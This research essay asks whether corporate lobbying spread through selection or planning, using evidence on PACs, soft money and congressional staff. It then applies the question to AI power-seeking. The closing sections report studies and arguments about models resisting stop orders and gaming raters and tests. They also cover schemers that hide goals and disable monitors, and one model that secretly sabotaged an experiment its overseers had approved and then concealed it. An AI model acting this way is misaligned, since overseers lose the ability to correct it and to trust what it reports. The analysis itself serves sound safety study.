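The policy analyst Mark Schmitt argued in *The Legend of the Powell Memo* (The American Prospect, 2005) that people had exaggerated the memo's importance long after it was written. Most histories of American conservatism did not mention it, and interest revived only after 1993, when the Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, discussed it in a report. Some of the institutions later credited to the memo already existed, such as Accuracy in Media, which was founded in 1969, two years before the memo. The brewer Joseph Coors said the memo had "stirred" him, but by one chronology he had already committed money to what became the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

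Schmitt accepted that the memo had helped persuade businessmen to enter politics and had led to one legal organization, the Pacific Legal Foundation. Otherwise he saw "no plan, just a lot of people writing their own memos" and starting organizations, many of which failed. If he is right, the political organizations that lasted were selected from many attempts, and survivorship bias made the memo look like their blueprint. A reader who knows which organizations lasted can easily find a document that seems to predict them, and may never see the documents that predicted something else. Even this memo does not fully match what happened, since Powell wanted most of the work to take place inside the Chamber and it did not.

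The newer records refute part of this argument. Schmitt believed people had forgotten the memo soon after the leak, and he had found no evidence that the founders and funders of the conservative movement read it in those years. But the task force was at work in 1973 and 1974, and The Lever reports that the industrialist Charles Koch read part of the memo aloud to a group of conservatives in 1974 and said it did not go far enough. *The Powell Memo Helped Create Project 2025* (Heer, 2024) quotes a 1974 letter in which the president of CBS wrote of trying "to correct the situation at CBS News," an effort Heer attributes to the task force. This is an unusually direct link between the plan and what an executive did in his own company.

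The evidence does not establish Heer's conclusion that the memo had an enormous effect. Maher acknowledges that many of the people involved already belonged to a growing conservative movement. On the day the task force met at Disney World, members of the Young Presidents' Organization, a club for business owners and executives, discussed the memo at a rival meeting in Dallas. People in several groups read it and took from it what they wanted. It may have encouraged them and given them a common language, but we do not know how much less they would have done without it.

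### A right that the unions won for business

Corporate PACs are a better test of timing because the government counted them. The table uses figures from the Federal Election Commission's *FEC Issues Semi-Annual Federal PAC Count*.

| Date | Corporate PACs | Labor PACs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1974 | 89 | 201 |
| November 24, 1975 | 139 | 226 |
| May 10, 1976 | 294 | 246 |
| End of 1976 | 433 | 224 |
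| End of 1978 | 785 | 217 |
| End of 1980 | 1,206 | 297 |
| End of 1982 | 1,469 | 380 |

More than two years after Anderson's columns, and well over a year after the Disney World conference, only 89 companies had PACs. The number grew by about 5 a month during most of 1975. On November 24, 1975, the Federal Election Commission ruled that the Sun Oil Company could use company funds to run a PAC and could ask both stockholders and employees for donations. Over the next five and a half months, the number grew by about 28 a month. As in Weber's example of people opening their umbrellas in the rain, hundreds of companies seem to have responded separately to the same legal news.

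Labor unions brought about much of the legal change that allowed business PACs. Epstein explains in *The Business PAC Phenomenon* (1979) that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, drafted the 1971 amendment that authorized PACs. An appeals court had ruled one union's political fund illegal, and the unions wanted to protect the others. The amendment gave companies the same right, but few labor leaders expected them to use it. In 1974 unions also led the campaign to let government contractors have PACs, because some unions held federal contracts to train workers, although most contractors were companies.

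The Lever credits the task force with a change to the rules on PACs in 1974. A week before the Disney World conference, an executive of the Olin Corporation described the lobbying effort in a letter and hoped that many companies would "follow our own pattern of political fundraising." Whyte later told the task force that Congress had enacted most of the reforms it wanted. Business and labor may both have lobbied for the change, since both stood to gain. But Whyte had a reason to claim success in front of his members, and Epstein's account explains why unions would support a measure that helped their opponents. Business leaders planned to use PACs, but the law that let them do so was largely the work of unions that had misjudged its effects.

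### Large companies first

Epstein counted the PACs of the 1,000 largest industrial companies in September 1978 and found that PACs became much rarer as companies got smaller. If the firms had all been following one plan, we might expect PACs to have been spread fairly evenly among them.

| Rank by revenue | Share with a PAC |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 70% |
| 51–100 | 68% |
| 101–150 | 60% |
| 151–200 | 50% |
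| 201–250 | 34% |
| 251–500 | 21% |
| 501–750 | 10% |
| 751–1,000 | 3% |

This pattern could result from start-up costs or from smaller companies beginning to copy larger ones, and a single count is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Time magazine reported that some quite small firms kept Washington lobbies because they considered it prestigious, as the theory of imitation would predict, but this is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement.

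Outside manufacturing, Epstein looked at the 50 largest companies in each of six industries. Twenty-six transportation companies, 25 banks and 23 utilities had PACs, compared with 15 retailers and 6 life insurers. Companies seem to have been more likely to set up a PAC when the federal government closely regulated their business. Insurers fit this pattern because they are regulated mainly by the states. The pattern supports a link between regulation and political activity, but it is weaker support for Vogel's claim about the new agencies, because the federal government had regulated banks and railroads for decades.

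Hart (2003), in *Companies in American National Politics*, objects to treating "business" as a single political actor. He prefers to explain each company's politics by its managers' preferences, its internal structure and what it has learned, and recommends Cyert and March's theory as a starting point. New rules, inflation and a recession would have made many companies miss their targets at about the same time and look for remedies. Hundreds of managers could then have deliberately hired lobbyists within a few years of one another without a joint plan.

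Selection among companies cannot explain the increase in the number with lobbyists. If 175 companies had lobbyists in 1971 and no company hired any afterward, at most 175 would still have had them in 1982, no matter how many of the others failed. New companies could have started with lobbyists, but the giant companies most likely to have PACs were mostly old. None of the rival accounts relies on companies failing because they did not lobby.

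### After the coalition broke up

In the late 1970s, business defeated a proposed consumer protection agency and a major labor law reform, and it later obtained lower taxes and less regulation. Waterhouse, in *Lobbying America*, follows the business coalition from its rise to its fragmentation. According to a summary of the book by Economic Sociology and Political Economy (2014), the coalition's unity did not last through the 1980s and many of its goals remained unmet.

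In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), the sociologist Mark Mizruchi attributes the coalition's breakup partly to its success. Once unions and regulators were weaker, executives had less reason to work together. Many chief executives also lost their jobs in a wave of takeovers in the 1980s, which left the rest more concerned with their companies' share prices. In Mizruchi's account, large companies kept seeking favors for themselves but lost much of their ability to act for business as a whole.

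Companies remained politically active after the threat receded. Drutman writes in New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* that many had hired their first lobbyists for these fights and kept them after winning. The number of corporate PACs rose from 1,469 at the end of 1982 to 1,816 at the end of 1988. Association leaders had helped bring companies into politics, but by then most companies evidently had their own reasons to stay.

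## How can a selected behavior be told from a planned one?

Many companies that hired lobbyists for the fights of the 1970s still had them ten years later. Their managers may have expected the lobbyists to remain useful, or the companies may have continued a habit that had served them well. Biologists face a similar problem, because an animal can do things that help it reproduce without trying to.

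### A taste for sugar

In evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped the mind, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that past selection gave an organism certain mechanisms, and that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits" rather than striving to leave as many descendants as it can. An adaptation-executor is a system that carries out behaviors that past selection favored, without pursuing survival or reproduction as a goal. A fitness-maximizer would instead do whatever leaves the most descendants in its present circumstances.

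The taste for sugar shows how a selected behavior differs from a planned one. Our ancestors were often short of calories, and a liking for sweet things led them to fruit. People still have that liking now that they live near shops full of chocolate. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste buds tried to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen.

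Tooby and Cosmides give another example from Israeli kibbutzim, which raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. These children later had little sexual interest in one another, because people tend not to be attracted to those they lived with closely in their first years, who in the past were usually relatives. On a kibbutz, the same mechanism puts people off suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that everyone maximizes fitness could still look for a hidden advantage, such as strangers being easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides complain that one can always construct such an account. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that every lobbying office is strategic can always think of some way it might benefit the organization.

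A behavior can follow a program and still be planned. A chess computer follows instructions that compare moves by the positions they would lead to, while a taste bud makes no such comparison. People in firms can compare outcomes this way, so we need to ask whether a particular behavior depends on what they expect. We also need to ask whose goal it serves, because a lobbyist may plan carefully to keep her job in an office that no longer does anything for the company.

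### Six predictions

The table compares two extreme cases. In one, firms keep their habits whatever happens, and only the success or failure of firms changes how common a habit is. In the other, managers understand their situation and choose what they expect to work.

| What to observe | If the behavior is a selected habit | If managers plan it |
|---|---|---|
| A new situation | The firm does what used to work | The firm does what its managers expect to work now |
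| The time before a penalty arrives | Nothing changes until the penalty has hurt some firms | Firms change once they learn of the penalty |
| A blocked route | The blocked activity stops and others stay the same | Effort moves to another route toward the same goal |
| The end of the benefit | The activity continues until it costs firms enough to shrink or close them | The activity stops, unless stopping costs more |
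| Concealment | Firms are no more secretive when someone starts watching | Firms hide the activity from those who would punish it |
| The source of change | Some firms enter, grow, shrink or close | Existing firms change what they do |

Suppose an American manufacturer expands into a country where ministers decide trade policy and the legislature has little say. A firm acting from habit would court legislators, as it does in Washington, while a firm that plans would find out who decides. The planning firm's managers might still get this wrong at first, so one mistake would not show that they were acting from habit.

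Timing helps tell the two apart because selection cannot act through a penalty that nobody has paid yet. If Congress passes a tax in January that takes effect the following January, any change in behavior during that year must have a cause other than selection by the tax.

How an organization responds when a behavior is blocked can help show what the behavior was for. If a law stops companies from giving money to political parties, a company that gave to gain influence has a reason to spend more on lobbying, while one that gave out of custom does not. But even a company that wanted influence will leave the money unspent if other ways of gaining it are too expensive or the gifts never achieved much.

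A planner would normally close a company's lobbying office when the benefit ends, as when the company sells the steel business that its lobbyists protected. Concealment does not by itself show planning, because selection can produce it too. A moth that looks like bark does not know that birds are hunting it. Concealment is better evidence of planning if it starts soon after someone begins to punish the behavior.

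Change within existing firms counts against selection among firms, but it could come from imitation or trial and error as well as from planning.

### How many firms would have to close?

Researchers can test for selection by failure by following a cohort, a group of firms that they observe from the same starting date. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms lobby at the start, and some years later 60 percent of the surviving firms do. Assume at first that no firm has started or stopped lobbying and no new firms have entered. Even if all 200 lobbying firms survive, they can make up 60 percent only of a group of about 333:

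closures needed = 800 − (200/0.60 − 200) ≈ 667.

So 83 percent of the firms without lobbyists must have closed. For that to happen in ten years, about 16 percent of those remaining would have to close each year, with no closures among the lobbying firms. If 20 lobbying firms also closed, 680 of the others would have to close.

If only 50 of the 800 firms that did not lobby closed, their closure would have raised the share of firms that lobby from 20 to 21 percent. For that share to reach 60 percent, 370 of the remaining 950 firms must have started lobbying. Selection by failure would then explain about one percentage point of the 40-point rise. New firms could also raise the share, but without closures, 1,000 would have to enter and all of them would have to lobby. Researchers can check for this by comparing companies' founding dates with the dates of their first lobbying reports.

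The companies that Kerr and colleagues followed are an extreme case, since lobbying spread among them although none closed.

Selection can also work through growth, so the test needs a second version that measures sales instead of counting firms. For lobbying firms to go from 20 to 60 percent of all sales, their sales must grow sixfold relative to those of other firms. If their sales grew 3 percentage points faster each year, as employment did at politically connected Italian firms, this would take about 60 years. If it took only ten, something other than this difference in growth must have caused most of the change. Neither version identifies why the existing firms changed, and neither do the productivity calculations that separate improvement within firms from shifts between them.

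### After the ban on soft money

A 2002 law stopped companies from giving soft money, the unlimited donations they had made to political parties from their own funds. Companies that wanted influence could still lobby or give through PACs.

Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, studied companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They first looked at the older limit on what a political action committee (PAC) can give a candidate. When a company's PAC reached this limit for at least one candidate, the company spent about $549,000 more on lobbying in that two-year election cycle. This estimate compares each company with itself and allows for changes in its industry. A different method gave estimates of $1.6 million or more. Companies did not also spend more on research, advertising, dividends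 or acquisitions when their PACs reached the limit, so they were not just spending more on everything.

This fits the prediction about blocked routes, but $549,000 is a lot to spend replacing a gift that the law caps at $10,000. An important bill before Congress might lead a company both to reach the limit and to hire more lobbyists. Fremeth and colleagues describe the result as a partial correlation, because the limit never changed during the years they studied.

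The 2002 ban on soft money changed the rules. Before it, companies whose PACs reached the contribution limit spent about $373,000 more on lobbying per election cycle than companies whose PACs did not. Afterward the difference was about $912,000, a rise of 145 percent. Personal gifts by the chief executives of companies at the limit did not change significantly. The lobbying data cover only one election cycle before the ban, and the comparison sorts companies by their PAC gifts, not by how much soft money they had given. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that lobbying replaced soft money.

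Money could also have gone to 527 groups, political committees that operate outside the parties. Steve Weissman and Ruth Hassan found that these groups did not replace the parties' soft money and that total soft money fell in 2004, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Study Looks at Independent 527s in 2004 Election*.

The law had partly closed this route too, which may explain why planning's prediction appears to have failed. Brookings' *Flap Over 527s Aside, McCain-Feingold Is Working as Planned* explains that, close to an election, 527 groups could not use corporate money for broadcast advertisements featuring federal candidates. Companies also had reasons to be careful. In Roll Call's *Donors Sit on Their Checkbooks* (2003), one person said that no company wanted to become the leading example of business "trying to get around these laws." A telecommunications lobbyist noted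 that Senator John McCain, who wanted to eliminate soft money, chaired the committee that oversaw the industry. If companies held back for these reasons, they were thinking ahead.

Soft money may not have been worth replacing. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) examined the share prices of about 450 large companies around the main decisions on campaign money since 1971. The ban on soft money ended roughly $300 million of corporate giving but had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies that gave. Investors seem to have thought the money bought very little. If managers agreed, they had no reason to replace it.

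### A pay raise that nobody wanted

Investors seem to have taken the 2007 lobbying law more seriously, because share prices fell at the companies that lobbied most. After a scandal over the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, Congress required lobbyists to report more often and raised the penalties for breaking the rules. It also more strictly enforced an older rule that congressional staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary had to wait a year after leaving before lobbying former colleagues.

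In *Sorting for K Street*, the political scientist Elisa Wirsching tested whether staff arranged their pay to avoid this wait, using the salaries of 59,471 full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016. Before the law, the number of people at each salary level changed smoothly across the 75 percent line. Afterward, about 18 percent more people were just below the line than just above it. The gap was larger in the Senate, where the rule prevented former staff from contacting any Senate office, than in the House, where it covered only the offices they had worked for.

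The arrival of lower-paid employees or the departure of well-paid ones could have produced this pattern, so Wirsching followed people who stayed. Those earning just below the salary that triggers the lobbying ban became about 3 percentage points less likely to cross it in a given year, and those just above it became 1.5 points more likely to drop below. One interviewee remembered a colleague telling an employer, "Don't give me this particular pay increase," because it would trigger the ban.

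These employees gave up money before the ban could affect them, which is hard to explain without foresight. In years when people moved from above the salary threshold to below it, their chance of leaving to become lobbyists was about 2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.5 percent a year. The lower salary may not have caused them to leave, since people who had already decided to become lobbyists had the most reason to avoid the ban, but taking a lower salary for that reason would also be planning.

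Employers of lobbyists seem to have adjusted too. Drutman and Cain, in *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, found that demand rose for senior Senate committee staff whom the rule did not cover. An earlier draft, which Election Law Blog summarizes, found that the law measurably affected whether people registered as lobbyists in their first year out of Congress but had much less effect on whether they eventually became lobbyists, apparently because many waited.

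### Lobbyists who left the register

The 2007 law also gave lobbyists a reason to work without registering. According to Huffington Post's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010), 548 lobbyists left the official register in 2007, 3,627 in 2008 and 1,467 in 2009. Two watchdog groups had blamed President Obama's restrictions on hiring lobbyists, but withdrew this explanation because most of the departures came before he took office. This reasoning assumes that lobbyists did not look ahead, but some who hoped for a job in his administration could have left the register early.

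Interviews support the 2007 law as a cause of the decline in registered lobbyists. In Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013), the political scientist Timothy LaPira attributed the decline to the law's heavier penalties and reporting duties. The lobbyists, lawyers and recruiters interviewed for Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) most often mentioned that law and Obama's order. But the Congressional Research Service found that the numbers of new registrations and terminations stayed about the same after 2007. It counted filings, including those from lobbying firms that no longer represented a client, so its figures may not show how many individual lobbyists left.

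People who spend less than 20 percent of their time lobbying do not have to register, so someone who leaves the register may not be hiding anything. Draca (2015), in *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door 'Shadow Lobbyists'*, looked for signs that unregistered people were lobbying more than that. The number of former congressional staff who worked at lobbying firms without ever registering rose from about 50 around 2007 to more than 120 by the end of 2014. Across 118 firms, each additional unregistered staffer was associated with 9.7 percent more lobbying revenue, compared with 7.8 percent for a registered one. If the unregistered staffers were equally good at their work but did a fifth as much lobbying, we would expect their figure to be about 1.6 percent.

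Draca accepts that the unregistered group may be more productive. Its members might also bring in clients without doing much lobbying themselves. The revenue figures therefore give grounds for suspecting concealment, but do not prove it.

### Lobbying on rules that do not exist yet

Interest groups often act before an agency proposes a rule. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2014) describes how they talk privately with regulators at this stage to influence the proposal or keep the subject off the agenda. Firms also lobby after a law passes, before the rules that implement it are in place. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) examines more than 630,000 lobbying reports and finds that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills from 1998 to 2012 took place after Congress had approved them. *Presence and influence in lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) counts more than 2,900 organizations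 that lobbied on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, while Congress was considering it or regulators were writing the rules.

No firm can have failed because of a rule that had not taken effect, so selection by that rule cannot explain this lobbying. Selection by earlier rules could still explain it if the surviving firms were ones that lobby on every bill in their field. The counts also omit affected organizations that did nothing. A stronger test would compare firms that a proposed rule would affect with similar firms that it would not, and check which changed their lobbying after the announcement. The study of the H-1B visa limit came close to doing this.

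A 2024 Supreme Court decision can be used to test whether firms stop lobbying agencies when the benefit shrinks. The decision ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had often deferred to agencies' readings of the law. Lowry and Volkova (2024), in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, found that share prices reacted more negatively at companies that had lobbied agencies. If investors were right that this lobbying had become less valuable, companies that plan should cut it and perhaps spend more on Congress or the courts, while companies acting from habit should keep lobbying the same agencies.

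### Where the tests cannot decide

A firm that plans and a firm that follows a successful habit may run identical Washington offices for thirty years if laws, competitors and officials stay the same. A sudden change in the law is much better evidence of which firm is planning than decades of stable conditions.

Selection can also produce planners. Tooby and Cosmides point out that even the human ability to plan depends on evolved mechanisms. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of someone who gets a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge and eats it. The person's hunger is a product of evolution, but they worked out how to satisfy it. Similarly, a company that has always promoted people who enlarge their departments may have managers who plan every acquisition carefully and find another if regulators block one. Their choice of purchases is planned, but selection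 among managers helps explain why the people in charge want to expand at all. To test that explanation, researchers would have to see what these managers do when growth is no longer profitable. Even then, managers who kept expanding might be doing it deliberately for their own pay and status.

Learning by trial and error can also look like planning. Suppose a company can no longer give soft money, tries several other ways to gain influence, and keeps the one that seems to work. In data that cover two years at a time, this would look like a deliberate switch. The congressional salaries are better evidence of planning because staff acted before the ban applied to them. Most staff who leave Congress for lobbying do so only once, so they had little chance to learn from their own mistakes, though they could learn from their colleagues' mistakes.

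A planner may also keep an office that is doing nothing useful, to avoid paying to set it up again later. An outsider who saw several quiet years could easily mistake this for habit. Records from those years might show whether the managers still expected to need the office, or whether anyone had asked if they would.

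## What does the distinction imply for AI systems?

Researchers who expect advanced AI systems to seek power argue either that the systems will work out that power helps them, or that the ones that seek it will spread.

### Fetching the coffee

The argument from reasoning goes back to Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do it if someone switches the robot off. A system with the goal of making paperclips will make more of them if it has money and computers, and fewer if someone changes its goal.

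Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the premises that lead from such examples to a catastrophe:

- Power helps with almost any final goal, so agents that reason well tend to seek it.
- Before releasing an agent, developers cannot be very confident that they have trained this tendency out of it.
- An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power would put humanity in danger.

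The second premise rests on the assumptions that intelligence does not bring good goals with it and that it is hard to make sure an AI system has the goals its developers chose. Tarsney is unsure how hard this will be and mainly examines the first premise. He represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by supposing that they are drawn at random, with each outcome equally likely to be the agent's favorite.

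A simple case shows why such an agent would usually seek power. Suppose one door lets the agent choose between outcomes X and Y, and another leads only to Z. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the favorite is behind the first door two times out of three. If the first door led to 99 of 100 possible outcomes, the agent would choose it 99 percent of the time.

But Tarsney proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. An agent might have to choose between more computers and less supervision, and which gives it more power may depend on what it wants to do. In that case, we cannot predict its choice without knowing its goal. Predictions are more reliable when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

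Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, let alone pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, political influence would be useful to almost any company, yet most never lobby.

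Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals, such as caring too much about whether people drink green tea. But the argument requires systems that care so little about people that they would disempower all of humanity. When he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but weaker evidence of how an agent would act if nobody asked the question. Treating goals as randomly drawn also describes our ignorance better than it describes development, since developers try to give their systems scruples. Much of the argument therefore depends on the second premise, that developers cannot be confident they have succeeded.

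Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no motive to preserve themselves. Living things must constantly repair and feed themselves, and evolution gave them a drive to do so, whereas a language model produces answers for people and takes its goals from their requests. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must have an animal's instincts. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not require an instinct, because an agent whose only goal is to finish a user's task has a reason to keep running until the task is done.

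### Companies that stop asking the board

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument from selection to AI. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he starts from the same three conditions Hodgson and Knudsen apply to firms: variation, inheritance and selection. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. He predicts that there will be many different systems, that companies and governments will adopt the ones that help them beat their rivals and give those systems more and more freedom, and that developers will then keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AI systems too.

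The AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021 how something similar could happen among companies without any single AI system trying to take over. In his story, companies hand their management to AI systems and trade mostly with one another. A board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that it will then serve the board less well, the board goes ahead because its competitors are doing the same. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, although every board would have preferred an agreement to slow down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that people could lose their influence as economies and governments stop needing human work.

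Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the pressure to produce does not determine what companies do with the proceeds. A company whose AI managers serve its shareholders can produce and invest as efficiently as its rivals and still use its wealth however the shareholders want.

The disagreement is partly about how much a company's growth slows if it keeps serving people. Suppose companies earn 10 percent a year. If one gives 1 percent of its profit to its owners and reinvests the rest, it grows by 9.9 percent, and a rival that reinvests everything needs about 760 years to become twice as large. If consulting the board instead cuts the company's growth to 5 percent, the rival needs only 15 years. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worries that companies would face the second kind of slowdown early, while they are racing to automate.

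### Dogs and airliners

Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are more like domestic animals than wild ones. People control which dogs breed and are unlikely to choose ones that bite people, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient. This is still selection, but it favors what the breeders want. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and copy, and they will probably try to reject selfish ones. This does not guarantee safety, because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

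Competition can also favor safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying became much safer as regulation and engineering improved. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers do not understand how the systems work inside. They reply that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genetics.

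However, breeders could usually see the traits they cared about. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters." Unlike a dog, an AI system might know what it is being selected for and could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a system that became selfish in some other way during training could still hide it.

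Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computers and money. Such systems would be like animals that had gone feral, and selection could favor the dangerous ones. But Boudry and Friederich think that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

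### Three ways to earn the same score

Selection also takes place inside a single AI system during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task and receives a score called a reward. The training program then strengthens whatever in the system led to high-scoring actions. Training therefore selects among patterns of computation within the system, much as a company can select among its routines.

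The blog post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses this idea to consider which motivations a trained system will have. Its example is a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a rating from another AI model. At least three kinds of agent could earn the highest reward.

One kind of AI agent, an "adaptation-executor," has habits that happen to score well, such as flattering the rater and writing code that passes faulty tests. It is like a person with a taste for sugar. A second, a "fitness-seeker," wants reward or continued influence for its own sake and works out how to get it. A third, a "schemer," has some distant goal, such as making paperclips. It earns high scores so that the developers will release it, which would give it a chance to gain power.

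The three may be impossible to tell apart during training. After release, the agent with habits will probably behave much as before, although some combinations of habits could be dangerous. The schemer may try to disable the systems that monitor it. Thorstad mentions a simpler case of a habit that continued after it stopped being useful. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they later gave it plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

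Training can favor systems that plan, because habits are of little use on unfamiliar tasks. A system that can work out what will score well will do better on those tasks, and training will strengthen its tendency to plan this way. But habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, and habits are quicker than planning. Training also cannot reward a trick that the system never tries. The post points out that current models often stay close to what they learned from text before reinforcement learning began.

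Developers can sometimes tell reward-seekers from schemers with what the post calls an honest test, in which they credibly promise a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants only reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A system that wants influence after release will refuse in order to avoid detection, and so will look well-behaved. Testing before release is therefore a second round of selection, which removes careless reward-seekers more easily than competent schemers.

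A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out AI systems' own reflection, which may be the main cause of their motives. It also predicts that AI systems will increasingly change by learning from one another, as people do through culture.

### What current models do

Imitation may explain some of the behavior of language models, because they learn from human writing, much of it by or about people who want to survive and get ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an AI assistant as one of many characters that a language model can simulate. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were running out of energy. Agents based on GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt presented the situation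 as a game. These percentages are consistent with as few as six trials of each kind, and none of the other five models attacked. Such a large change after rewording the prompt is easier to explain if the model was playing a role than if it had a settled wish to survive.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $500,000 or becoming a senior executive at Google. Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give them power without force. This preference was no stronger in more capable models, which were strongly averse to power that depends on force. Many models also moderately preferred outcomes in which systems like themselves would multiply. These choices do not show whether a model prefers power as a means to something else, learned the preference from human writing, or would act on it.

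Tests in which models can act are more informative. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of a simulated computer and a series of ordinary maintenance jobs. They looked for actions that went beyond the job, such as a model giving itself permanent access. After human checks, they counted 40 cases in 2,800 tasks. The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 percent.

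More than half of these cases came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started later jobs in the queue before anyone had given it instructions. Azarm and colleagues think much of its behavior was confusion rather than strategy. Threatening to shut the models down for poor results did not raise the average rate of power-seeking, as it should have if they were planning to survive. However, Claude Opus 4.6 returned to failed jobs to get its score above the threshold, and openly gave that as its reason.

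The models were more likely to resist an order to stop. When a security alert with the correct code told them to abandon their work, Opus 4.6 rejected it in 60 to 70 percent of runs and GPT-5.2 in about 40 percent. One reason they gave was that the message might be a trick. Developers train models to distrust impostors, so this may be a useful habit misapplied, but it would still be dangerous in an emergency. The jobs were short, and companies have since released more capable models, so the low rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it worked for weeks with much more freedom.

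*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer signs of planning. In a fictional AI laboratory, managers overruled a model's objection to an experiment that might harm another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that canceling the experiment openly would alert the staff, who would probably restart it, so it chose a method they would not notice. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, but in this run the action was consistent with the reasoning.

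Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although most sometimes did so openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would produce failures, so these rates can't be taken as typical, just as the chance of success can't be estimated from a list of famous companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It was also protecting another system, not gaining power for itself. The case is therefore better evidence that a model can plan to deceive people than that it will seek power.

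Developers are cautious about what such tests establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 as low rather than very low, because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

### What are corporations evidence for?

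Corporations are a natural comparison for AI systems because they also pursue growth and influence, and we have long records of them. But corporations and AI systems differ in several ways that affect selection.

| | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rivals copy visible practices fairly well and complex routines badly | Anyone who has a model's files can copy it exactly |
| Time between generations | Years or decades | Months between new models, and much less for a copy |
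| Source of variation | Founders, accidents and managers' searches | Mostly changes that developers make, plus differences in training, instructions and memory |
| Foresight | Managers, who often satisfice | Developers, and perhaps the systems themselves |

Exact copying removes one obstacle that Yudkowsky saw to the evolution of corporations. Selection can also work much faster when copying takes few resources. If copies of an AI agent with some trait multiplied 5 percent faster each day than copies without it, the trait's share would rise from 40 to 90 percent in about 53 days, compared with 48 years for the Washington offices.

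Perfect copies do not vary, though, so selection also needs a source of new traits. In AI systems, new traits come mostly from developers, who often replace a whole model at once and borrow methods from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development less like natural selection. A habit that made one model popular may not appear in the next. So slow selection among firms is poor evidence that selection among AI systems would be slow, especially if the systems controlled their own copying.

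Corporations are better evidence that competition and imitation can spread a behavior that nobody chose for the whole industry, and that the behavior can outlast its original purpose. Their history is also a reason not to assume that every common behavior helped companies survive.

As Yudkowsky has argued, corporations are a poor guide to what a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would do, because they are limited by the abilities of the people in them. Adding people does not always help. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. A corporation also depends on customers, courts, and employees who may refuse an order or report a crime. A superintelligence might need none of them. The fact that no corporation has taken over the world is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence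 could not.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

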